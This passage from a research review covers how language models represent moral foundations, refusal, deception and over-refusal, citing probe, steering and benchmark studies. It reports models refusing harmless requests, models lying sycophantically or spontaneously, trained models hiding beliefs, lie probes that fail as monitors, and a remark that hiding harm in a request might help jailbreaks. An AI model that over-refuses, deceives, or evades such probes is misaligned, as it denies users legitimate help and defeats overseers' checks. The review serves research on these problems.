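For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson built six non-moral probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. The average cosine between them was only 0.013. Contrasting six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences raised the average to 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected for unrelated concepts with a common baseline, as in the triangle example in an earlier section. A shared baseline can't explain the 0.26 for the moral probes, because each moral sentence had its own neutral twin.

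The non-moral comparison provides limited evidence because tense and sentiment are largely unrelated, whereas care and fairness are both kinds of moral concern. Six kinds of weather or sport would probably share a component too. Moral sentences are also more emotional than neutral ones, and Reblitz-Richardson did not compare them with emotional sentences that have no moral content. The shared component could therefore represent emotion, disapproval or morality in general.

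The individualizing and binding groups were again absent. In the table above, cosines within the two groups average 0.265, and those across them average 0.26. Reblitz-Richardson tested the difference by comparing the theory's grouping with every other way to divide six foundations into two groups of three. There are

$$\frac{1}{2}\binom{6}{3} = 10$$

such divisions. Even if the theory's grouping had come first, one of ten groupings would come first by chance, so the smallest possible $p$-value is 0.10. The test could never have reached the usual threshold of 0.05, whatever the data. The actual $p$-values in the 1B model were between 0.40 and 0.80, and the theory's grouping never ranked higher than fourth. This is a lack of evidence for the groups, and a small effect could still exist.

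More sentences would not fix the problem, because the limit comes from the number of foundations. Yu and colleagues' five foundations would also allow only ten divisions into groups of two and three. Zakharin and Bates's seven factors, two individualizing and five binding, would allow 21 divisions, which would lower the smallest possible $p$-value only to 0.048.

In OLMo-2 1B, care and sanctity were paired most often, sharing a cluster at 10 of 16 layers. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that both are about protecting something, people for care and sacred things for sanctity. There is reason for caution, because the table shows a below-average cosine of 0.23 between the two at layer 7. Yu and colleagues found that these two foundations stood apart from the rest, so a clustering method may sometimes group them only because neither fits with the others.

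Reblitz-Richardson clustered OLMo-2 7B's activations for the moral sentences without using the labels, and the clusters hardly matched the foundations. Their adjusted mutual information was 0.032, where 1 is a perfect match and about 0 is a random one. A probe trained on the labels can detect a foundation, but the foundations are not the main way the model's activations for moral sentences differ.

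Reblitz-Richardson also repeated the analysis with 30 of Clifford and colleagues' original vignettes. The average cosine between foundations was again positive. However, each foundation's direction from the vignettes had a cosine of only 0.07 to 0.21 with its direction from the sentence pairs. The care directions from the two sets of texts were therefore less similar than the care and fairness directions typically are within one set. The estimates are noisy because there were only five vignettes per foundation, and this noise would lower the cosines between the two sets. Still, much of what these directions capture may be specific to the texts that produced them.

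### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Yu and colleagues emphasise how separable the moral foundations are, while Reblitz-Richardson emphasises what they share. Much of this difference arises because the two studies subtracted different things.

Suppose that an activation, measured relative to neutral text, has four numbers. The first represents disapproval of any broken rule, the second moral seriousness, the third cruelty and the fourth cheating. Breaking a social norm gives (2, 0, 0, 0), a care violation gives (2, 1, 3, 0) and a fairness violation gives (2, 1, 0, 3). The directions then depend on the contrast:

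| Contrast | Care direction | Fairness direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | (2, 1, 3, 0) | (2, 1, 0, 3) | 0.36 |
| Social-norm violation | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) | 0.10 |
| The other foundation | (0, 0, 3, −3) | (0, 0, −3, 3) | −1 |

Contrasting care and fairness with neutral text leaves everything the two foundations share in both of their directions. Contrasting them with social-norm text removes the general disapproval but keeps the moral seriousness. Contrasting them with each other removes both, and makes the two directions exact opposites. With five equally distinct foundations, each contrasted with the other four, the cosine between any two directions would be −0.25.

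So one model could produce both sets of results. Where the studies can be compared, they mostly agree: the foundations are distinguishable in base models, loyalty is close to authority, and the individualizing and binding groups don't appear.

### Whether the results favour one theory

Yu and colleagues conclude that separable directions support theories with several moral concerns over theories based on harm alone. This doesn't follow, because dyadic morality also allows different kinds of wrong to look different. A model can distinguish a post about cheating from one about disgusting behaviour for much the same reason that it can distinguish cooking from sport. The contrasts also remove part of what the foundations share, which is where a common harm component would be. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how their geometry relates to dyadic morality.

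Reblitz-Richardson's shared component looks more promising for dyadic morality, but nothing shows that it represents harm. Researchers could test this by asking people to rate how harmful and how wrong each vignette seems, then computing a perceived-harm direction from the care vignettes alone. If dyadic morality is right, this direction should also track how wrong a model judges the sanctity vignettes to be. Removing it should then make the model judge both the sanctity vignette about the man with the chicken and the care vignette about the teenager laughing at the amputee as less wrong. If only the judgement of the teenager changed, the foundations would look more independent.

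Finding that a model connects purity with harm would not show that people's minds do the same. Human writing about purity often mentions harm, so a model could connect the two even if people's minds keep them separate.

The other two theories have been tested even less. Neither study tested for the seven domains of morality as cooperation. Yu and colleagues used social-norm violations as a baseline, with Turiel's distinction between moral and conventional violations in mind, but their Reddit test compared moral posts with non-moral ones, and a non-moral post may not describe a broken convention.

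### Whether refusal uses the moral directions

A model could represent all six foundations without using them to decide whether to refuse. Yu and colleagues did not measure refusal. The closest study is *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* by Reblitz-Richardson (2026), who also created the six probes. It compared moral directions with refusal directions in four instruction-trained models of 7 to 20 billion parameters.

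In OLMo-3 7B, about 16% of the refusal direction's length lay within the space spanned by the six moral foundation directions. Random directions with the same statistical spread as the model's activations often had a similar share, and 5% of them had more than 25%. By comparison, moral directions that were not used to build the space had more than 50% of their length within it.

Reblitz-Richardson details a weakness in this comparison. The refusal direction comes from a closing token just before the reply, while the moral directions come from an average over the text. At that closing token, activations vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, and even genuinely moral directions do not stand out from random ones. Low overlap between directions from such different places is therefore weak evidence that refusal does not depend on morality. For the same reason, Llorente-Saguer's two harm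 directions could both detect harm despite being 73 degrees apart.

An experiment on the activations gives better evidence. Reblitz-Richardson used pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling an employer's funds and one for help managing them honestly. The experiment copied part of one request's activations into the other and measured how far the model's activations then moved along the refusal direction. A similar measurement used the direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgements. The transfer score is

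$$R(k) = \frac{\text{effect of copying only } k \text{ moral directions}}{\text{effect of copying everything}}$$

In OLMo-3, with 42 pairs for refusal, the scores were:

| Moral directions copied | Effect on moral judgement | Effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying more moral directions kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal stopped growing after the third. Copying a single harmfulness direction produced 33% of the full effect on refusal, more than copying all 16 moral directions did. In this model, refusal seems to depend on whether the request looks harmful, and only a little on other moral information.

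The evidence for a gap between judgement and refusal is suggestive at best. A related estimate of the gap was 0.21, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.39, and Reblitz-Richardson calculates that about 140 pairs would be needed to establish whether the gap exists. The refusal scores also measure activations rather than replies. There was little refusal to study, since OLMo-3 refused at most about 17% of even the most harmful requests in one graded set.

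In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, copying the moral directions produced 0.85 of the full effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgement, while copying the harmfulness direction alone produced 0.59. Refusal in this model seems to use a broad range of moral information. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between, but there were too few pairs to draw a conclusion. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, the refusal direction resembled the harmfulness direction more than the rest of the moral space, but Reblitz-Richardson did not run the copying experiment on it.

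If further research confirms these differences, a jailbreak that hides the harm in a request but leaves it sounding immoral might work better on OLMo-3 than on Llama. The models differ in both training data and safety training, so it is hard to tell which caused the differences.

### From harm categories to moral foundations

The harm categories in safety datasets cover only part of the moral foundations, as a rough mapping of CatQA's 11 categories shows:

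| Harm category | Closest foundation | Victim, as dyadic morality would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Child abuse | care; also sanctity for sexual abuse | the child |
| Physical harm | care; perhaps sanctity for self-harm | another person, or oneself |
| Hate, harassment and violence | care and fairness | a person or group |
| Fraud and deception | fairness | the person deceived |
| Economic harm | fairness | investors, workers or owners |
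| Malware and viruses | fairness and care | the computer's owner |
| Privacy violation | liberty and fairness | the person exposed |
| Illegal activity | authority, plus others that depend on the crime | depends on the crime |
| Political campaigning | fairness for misinformation; otherwise unclear | voters, if anyone |
| Adult content | sanctity | unclear if everyone consents |
| Tailored financial advice | none | the person asking, if the advice is bad |

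No safety category is mainly about loyalty, and ordinary safety policies don't cover copying in an exam, breaking a curfew or sex with a chicken. The moral psychology vignettes also describe things people do, while safety datasets contain requests for help, so a model may classify an act as wrong without classifying a question about it as harmful.

Safety benchmarks usually group harms differently from moral psychology. *DANGERLENS* (2026) combines the categories of several benchmarks into eight, based on how the harm happens or who or what it targets. It puts taking money and deceptive influence in separate categories, although both would count as unfair, and it separates injuring others from injuring oneself, although both involve suffering. If a model's harm directions followed such a scheme, they would look disorganised to a researcher who expected them to match moral foundations.

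No study seems to have compared the directions for harm categories with those for moral foundations. Reblitz-Richardson's comparison comes closest, but it uses one direction for refusal and another for harm. A proper comparison would take both sets of directions from the same token and layer, and contrast both with neutral twins. Otherwise, differences in method could hide a real match or create a false one. For now, the best option is to look at the categories on which the theories disagree.

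Consensual adult content is the clearest of these. Moral Foundations Theory would class objections to it under sanctity, which includes the idea that people should rise above carnal desires. Under dyadic morality, people who object perceive some harm, such as harm to the performers or to family life. *Perceived offensiveness to the self, not that to others* reports that people support censoring sexual media when they find it offensive themselves, not because they think others would. That fits a reaction of disgust somewhat better than concern for victims, though offence to others is not the same as harm to them.

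Park and colleagues found that adult content and hate and harassment had equally strong effects on models' harm judgements after they removed the general harm direction, and that these effects were among the strongest remaining. Yu and colleagues found that models represent sanctity separately, which could explain the result for adult content. It does not readily explain the result for hate and harassment, which are mainly violations of care.

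Tailored financial advice poses the opposite problem, because it violates no moral foundation. Companies restrict it for legal reasons and would presumably lift the restriction if the law changed, so the restriction is a convention in Turiel's sense. If models distinguished morality from convention when they refuse, their refusals of professional advice should differ from their refusals of hate speech or crime. Yet in Joad and colleagues' measurements on Gemma-2-9B-IT, the refusal direction for professional advice was much closer to those for hate speech and crime than to the one for incomplete requests. When refusing, that model therefore seems to group violations of a company's rules with moral wrongs.

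Copyright is a similar case, but the theories differ more on it. HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, includes copyright alongside weapons, cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Moral Foundations Theory would probably count copying a book as unfair, while morality as cooperation has a separate domain for property. Li and colleagues found that refusals about intellectual property formed their own cluster, as the second theory would predict, but companies' fear of lawsuits could explain this equally well. Training may also cover copyright poorly. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) excluded HarmBench's copyright items from its tests because even fully safety-trained models did badly on them.

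Insulting a national flag is a form of disloyalty that CatQA doesn't cover. *Moral conformity in a digital world* uses flag-burning as an example of an act that conservatives judge much more harshly than liberals do, whereas both groups condemn kicking a dog. The theory of dyadic morality would explain this difference by saying that conservatives perceive harm to the nation or its soldiers. Few developers train models to refuse requests for poems mocking a flag, so these requests could show whether moral information affects refusal without training specific to them. Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest that Llama-3.1-8B should refuse them more often than OLMo-3 does, even after adjusting for Llama's higher overall refusal rate.

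## Deception: a kind of harm or a separate concept

CatQA puts fraud and deception in a single harm category, but most everyday deception isn't fraud. People bluff at cards, invent excuses to get a friend to a surprise party, and write novels with lying narrators. If a model represents deception only as a kind of harm, its representation of a request for a surprise-party excuse should have little in common with its representation of a request for a phishing email. If it has a separate concept of deception, the two representations should be similar in that respect, even if the model refuses only the phishing request.

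### Four meanings of deception

Researchers use the word for at least four things:

| Meaning | Example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | A user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia | correct it |
| A request for help deceiving someone | A user wants a text message that pretends to come from a bank and asks for PINs | refuse, because someone would probably lose money |
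| A description of someone lying | A user asks why Othello believes Iago's lies | answer |
| A lie by the model | A sales assistant knows that a helmet gives over 5% of users a severe allergic reaction, but tells a buyer with sensitive skin that only a tiny fraction have problems | tell the truth |

Refusal is the right response to a request for help with deception, but only when the deception would probably hurt someone. In the helmet example from *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025), a language model plays a sales assistant who lies to a buyer. Refusing would not fix that lie, because the buyer asked a reasonable question. But if the shop's owner told the assistant to hide the defect, the assistant should decline.

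Most research on how models internally represent truth and lying concerns false statements and the model's own lies. This research is relevant to refusal only if the activation directions it identifies also represent deception in users' requests.

### How researchers build truth and deception probes

A truth direction separates true statements from false ones. In work from around 2023, Marks and Tegmark, among others, recorded a model's activations on simple statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", then trained a probe to tell them apart. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such probes could fail on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Japan". In 2024 Bürger and colleagues explained this failure with two directions:

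$$x \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose $t_G = (1, 0)$ and $t_P = (0, 2)$. A probe trained only on affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 2). A true negated statement differs from the average by (1, −2), so it scores 1 − 4 = −3, while a false one scores 3. The probe therefore labels true negated statements false and false ones true. A probe trained on both kinds of statement learns the general truth direction, (1, 0).

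A deception probe is meant to detect a model's intention to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common design. Researchers tell the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. They insert the same factual statement as its reply either way, dropping the last five tokens so that the probe's input doesn't show whether the statement is true. They then train the probe to distinguish which instruction the model received.

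Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who introduced this design, reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found an error in how the released code set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2%.

A deception probe may detect the instruction to lie without detecting any lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a control experiment in which probes separated replies given under different instructions, even though the replies made no claim that could be true or false.

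### From false statements to lies by the model

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes trained on one kind of truth also work on other kinds and on lying. They used statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. An ethical statement counted as true if people generally approve of the behaviour it describes, such as giving a jury correct information. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one type also worked well on the other four.

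The probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lie, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One was sycophantic lying, in which the model changes its answer to please the user. Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then repeated them with a biography describing the user as an expert who preferred a different answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to the user's answer.

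In the other test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and a true statement counted as the lie because it went against what the user expected. This label is debatable, since a dishonest character who says something true has arguably not lied. A probe trained on these labels scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, well below chance, so it was partly detecting literal truth and marking true statements as lies.

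A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on each of them, so Ying and colleagues conclude that both general and specific truth directions exist. However, the general direction may be a combination of specific ones that the model never uses as a whole. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B with these directions, most of the specific ones slightly increased its preference for correct over wrong answers, while the general one slightly reduced it.

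They also found that ordinary cosine similarity explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes carried over. A weighted version explained 98%:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ gives more weight to directions along which the activations vary a lot. The probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have an ordinary cosine of 0. But if the first activation coordinate has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, their weighted cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, so they would rank most texts similarly. A deception direction and a harm direction could likewise have a low ordinary cosine and still rank most texts similarly.

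Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, instead of directions. In twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, Pandey ranked the heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to prompts in which a user stated a correct or an incorrect belief. The two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads. Turning off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreeing with false beliefs from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy at judging facts barely changed.

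This is compatible with the failed probes, because the same heads can write different directions for different tasks. The prompts also contain a false statement by the user, so the heads may be responding to that statement rather than to a lie the model is about to tell.

### Instructed, spontaneous and trained lies

Most deception probes are trained on lies that a prompt asked for. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares these with spontaneous lies, which Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct told when a scenario gave it a reason to lie but did not tell it to. The directions for instructed and spontaneous lies had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, compared with 0.011 by chance. A probe trained on spontaneous lies was 98% accurate on instructed ones. The best probe trained on instructed lies was 89% accurate on spontaneous ones, compared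 with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous lies.

Spontaneous lies were almost undetectable at the last token of the prompt, where accuracy was 53%. Joad and colleagues took their refusal directions from about this point, just before the reply. A check there might catch a request for help with a scam but miss a lie the model tells in its reply.

Lies told in a role are harder for probes to detect. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had models answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They labelled an answer as a lie if it contradicted the ordinary assistant's answer, although one could equally describe the character as sincere. They then placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt, so that a probe could no longer succeed just by recognising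 the prompt.

In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. These are some of the AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B:

| What the probe learned from | Answers after their original prompts | Answers after the same character prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
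| Stories with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Statements plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Values far below 0.5 in the last column mean that a probe usually ranked the obedient wrong answer as more truthful than the disobedient correct one. Many "truth" probes therefore partly detect whether the model is following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data for their own probe, shown in the last row, to avoid this problem.

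Natarajan and colleagues give an example of the same mistake. A model playing a Boeing spokesperson had instructions to protect the company's reputation but truthfully answered a question about known software problems. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive.

Trained lies are even harder to detect than prompted ones. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models with hidden behaviours, including one that assumed the user was female but denied having any information about the user's gender. They kept only examples where the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. The standard probe's median balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on lies and on honest answers, fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones. A probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly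 because the team had used that reasoning to choose the examples.

### Reading about a lie and helping with one

*AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents falsifying information while using software tools. Gemini generated the records, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed them. The probes were therefore detecting another model's lies, so the results are better evidence about how a model represents descriptions of lying than about how it represents its own lying.

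The probe for falsification reached an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the deceptive records at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 18.9% at 1%. These false-alarm rates are per turn. If a monitor flagged a task whenever any turn crossed the threshold, and false alarms were independent, even the 1% rate would lead it to flag about 10% of honest ten-turn tasks.

None of these studies tested whether a probe for the model's own lies also detects requests for help deceiving someone. Park and colleagues computed a direction for requests about fraud and deception, but their prompt pairs don't isolate deception. One harmful prompt asks how to use a stolen ID to claim someone's tax refund, and the harmless version asks how to claim one's own, which removes the theft, the deception and the harm all at once.

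As described earlier, the residual for deception had little effect on the models' harm judgements. The models may still have a separate concept of deception, because the test measured only judgements of whether a request could cause harm. The residual could have contained a direction that meant "someone is being misled" without affecting those judgements.

### Overlap with harm and refusal

None of these studies reports the cosine similarity between a deception direction and a harmfulness or refusal direction. The closest result on harm comes from Ying and colleagues, who found that probes for factual truth also rank approved behaviour above disapproved behaviour. Llama-3.3-70B's representations of truth and moral approval therefore overlap somewhat, perhaps because both are ways of being correct. Part of the overlap could also arise because some of the ethical statements, like the one about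 the jury, are about honesty.

The closest measurement of how deception relates to refusal is about moral disapproval in general. Reblitz-Richardson compared the refusal direction with the direction that separates approving from disapproving judgements, at a token just before the reply. The cosines were 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B, all within the range for random directions. A model could therefore represent a lie as wrong without being more likely to refuse to help with it.

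Huan and colleagues tried to separate lying from malice. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found one direction for lying and another that runs from white lies to malicious ones. When they told the model to tell malicious lies, it did so 56% of the time. Steering along the second direction raised this to 71%, and steering the other way lowered it to 5%. This suggests that how malicious a lie is can vary separately from whether the model lies. But the second direction may partly represent rudeness, since in their example about a badly baked cake, steering along it mostly made the replies more insulting.

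Berg and Lulla (2026) claim a stronger separation in *Exploitation Without Deception*. They increased three sparse autoencoder features linked to manipulation, rule-breaking and disregard for consequences in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The model became more willing to exploit people and retaliate against them, but its answers to questions about deception did not change.

Their main test had only two such questions, however, and the model gave the lowest possible score on both before and after steering. In a separate deception game, the model gave the same answers even when a prompt told it to be Machiavellian, so the game may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change. The steered model also became more willing to let a useful misunderstanding continue and to hide a sexually transmitted disease from a partner. Berg and Lulla didn't count these as deception, but many people would.

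### Four hard cases

If a model treats deception as wrong in itself, it should show some sign of disapproval even when nobody gets hurt. If it disapproves only of harm, the sign should be missing in the harmless cases:

| Request | Who is misled | Likely harm | Deception matters only through harm | Deception is wrong in itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An excuse to get a friend to a surprise party | the friend, for an hour | none | no disapproval | slight disapproval |
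| A plan for bluffing at poker | opponents, who expect it | lost stakes | little or none | depends on whether consent makes it acceptable |
| A story with a lying narrator | readers, who chose fiction | none | none | none, unless the model reacts to any mention of lying |
| A phone script for posing as someone's bank | the customer | lost savings | strong disapproval | strong disapproval |

Natarajan and colleagues trained probes for 16 types of deception in Gemma-2-9B-IT and compared their scores. Scores from the probe for white lies, such as the surprise party excuse, correlated at 0.84 to 0.97 with those from the probes for forgery, tricks and evasion. A classification by harm would have put white lies and forgery far apart. However, the replies used in training were plain facts, such as facts about whales, so any harm appeared only in the wording of the instructions.

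Models' answers about kind lies also change with the prompt. In *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct discussed lying to a mother with late-stage dementia to spare her distress. It recommended gently repeating the truth in response to one version of the prompt, but suggested that her comfort might matter more in response to another. *TactfulToM* (2025) reports that even leading models at the time were worse than people at understanding white lies, especially the emotional reasons for them. A model might therefore condemn a kind lie because it fails to recognize the kind motive, even if it doesn't treat all lying as wrong.

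The evidence on bluffing is weaker. The bluff probe was in a looser group with the probes for concealment, impersonation and outright lies, so the model doesn't seem to distinguish bluffing from other kinds of deception. But the probe was trained on instructions to bluff, so it doesn't show whether the model treats bluffing as wrong.

The results for fiction are mixed. Probes for joking and role-play formed a group separate from the deception probes. But the standard deception probe flagged many harmless replies that contained fiction, and von Klinski and colleagues found that their own probe performed worst on fictional characters. A story with a lying narrator could therefore trigger a deception probe even if the model would not refuse to write it.

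The scam script is the only one of the four requests that a model should clearly refuse, but a refusal wouldn't show which of the two positions is right, because both predict it.

### What would settle the question

The case for treating deception as a kind of harm is mainly that people object to it because of the damage it does. Companies prohibit scams because they hurt people, and text about lying often describes the harm it causes. Training can also link the two. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found that fine-tuning models on misaligned examples can make them dishonest.

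Probes can detect falsehoods and instructions to lie even when the subject is harmless, such as the locations of cities, which suggests that deception is a separate concept from harm. Deception may also involve many directions. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed directions that detected deceptive arguments and looked for new ones. They found 20 in a 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in larger ones.

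The arguments that deception is a kind of harm and that it is a separate concept partly address different questions. A model could have a clear concept of deception and still treat only harmful deception as objectionable. We therefore need to test separately whether a model has the concept and whether the concept affects its moral judgements or refusals.

Four kinds of request would make this possible:

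| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | invite Maya to her birthday party | threaten to publish Maya's private photos unless she pays |
| Deceptive | get Maya to her surprise party with an excuse | pose as Maya's bank to get her PIN |

Researchers could compute a deception direction from many pairs like the two harmless requests, then test whether it separates pairs like the two harmful ones. Detecting harm in general would not be enough to separate the harmful pairs, because both requests in each pair are harmful. If the direction worked across many topics, the model would have a concept of deception that doesn't depend on harm.

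To test disapproval, let $s$ be how wrong the model judges each request to be, and compare

$$\Delta_{\text{harmless}} = s_{\text{deceptive, harmless}} - s_{\text{honest, harmless}}$$

$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = s_{\text{deceptive, harmful}} - s_{\text{honest, harmful}}$$

If deception itself makes the model more likely to refuse, both differences should be positive. If only harm does, both should be near zero, provided that people rate the two harmful requests as equally damaging.

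Ablating the deception direction would test its role in refusal. If the model then helped with the bank scam but still refused the blackmail, that would show its refusals of scams depend partly on recognising deception. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that the more closely a steering vector aligned with the refusal direction, the more it reduced the success of attacks. This suggests that a deception direction with little such alignment would have little effect on refusals.

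We could also look at cases where honesty causes the harm. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) asks models whether New York City is in the United States, and tells them that a hospital will lose power for a minute, an hour, a day or a week if they say yes. A model that weighs only harm should lie even to prevent the one-minute cut, while one that also counts lying itself as wrong might tell the truth when the cut lasts a minute and lie when it lasts a week. The paper finds that models are more honest when they reason before answering, but they may have concluded that the threat isn't real.

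## Why harmless requests get refused

A model that reacts to deception of any kind might refuse to write a harmless excuse to keep a surprise party secret. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) defines over-refusal as refusing when a safe and plausible answer is possible. One of its examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. People can disagree about such cases, since a shoplifter could send the same message.

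### How often models over-refuse

XSTest, which several results in earlier sections rely on, consists of 250 prompts that people wrote by hand. Cui and colleagues automated the process. They had Mixtral 8x7B, a model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and turn each one into five prompts that sound alarming but should be safe. For instance, a question about how to kill a person became a request for help making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models then voted on whether each new prompt was safe. This produced 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000 that several leading models had refused.

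The hard subset probably contains some prompts that models are right to refuse. Cui and colleagues estimate that up to about 1.8% of the prompts that pass the vote are harmful. That would be up to about 1,440 of the 80,000 prompts, which is more than the total number in the hard subset. Selecting prompts that models refuse also tends to select the harmful ones.

Among 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also refused more of the hard safe ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Many models therefore seem to have become safer partly by refusing more prompts that sound dangerous, whether or not they are harmful.

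The measured rate also depends on what counts as a refusal. Cui and colleagues searched the replies to their full set for stock phrases. Kim and Kim told human raters to count a reply as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core information. A search for phrases would miss such replies.

The choice of benchmark matters even more. *FalseReject* (2025) compares the refusal rates of eight older models on several sets of safe prompts, including its own:

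| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 17.6% | 23.1% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8% | 3.5% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.6% | 4.3% | 31.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 7.2% | 0.7% | 18.3% |
| Average of all eight | 12.1% | 6.2% | 40.7% |

Even the order of the models changes. Llama-3.3-70B refuses more than Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest but less on FalseReject.

Newer models rarely refuse XSTest prompts. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six commercial models in August 2026, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They refused 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of FalseReject prompts. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of prompts, and a separate classifier blocked another 17.4%, which Opus 5's internal grouping of harms cannot explain.

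Over-refusal can also be concentrated in one field. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on the benign tier, which had only 12 prompts, with five attempts at each. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time across all tiers, but 86.7% when the same prompts were framed differently.

For models that read images, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025), in *DUAL-Bench*, measured over-refusal by harm category. They rendered a sentence as an image, such as a question about how to make napalm, and asked 18 models to describe the image. The harmless version of this image asks how to make lasagna. These are some of the results:

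| Model | Refused, harmful text | Refused, harmless text | Described the image and warned about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 14.5% | 0.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.9% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 70.3% | 12.7% | 0.7% |

The GPT-5 family refused 25% of images about suicide and self-harm, 7% of those about child sexual exploitation and almost none about privacy or intellectual property. GPT-4.1 and the Llama models refused often in every category, though less often for privacy and intellectual property.

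These rates count as refusals some replies that described the image and added a warning, which Ren and colleagues consider the ideal response. If all such replies were counted as refusals, GPT-5 Nano's real refusal rate was only about 1.6%. Many of the GPT-5 family's "refusals" on self-harm may therefore be good answers. Llama 4 Scout refused harmless images mostly because it tried to follow the text instead of describing it.

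Changes unrelated to harm also affected refusal rates. Adding visual noise behind the text raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82%. The images contained only text, so the rates may not apply to photographs or memes.

### Three explanations

A model might refuse a harmless request because it misjudges the request as harmful. It might judge the request harmless but refuse anyway. Or harmless wording that appeared in its harmful training examples might have become tied to refusal. Each explanation makes different predictions:

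| Explanation | Harmfulness signal for the request | What should reduce refusals |
|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges the request as harmful | high | context showing that the request is harmless |
| The model judges it harmless but refuses anyway | low | weakening the refusal direction and leaving the harmfulness direction alone |
| Harmless wording became tied to refusal | high or low | rewording the request, or training on harmless requests with similar wording |

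The wording explanation is compatible with the other two because it concerns how the model learned the error. Training could have tied a phrase such as "locked filing cabinet" to the model's representation of harm, or directly to refusal.

Zhao and colleagues found that models' internal representations of wrongly refused requests cluster with those of harmless ones at the end of the instruction. This supports the idea that models refuse these requests despite classifying them as harmless. However, the pattern is an average across the group, so models may still misclassify individual requests.

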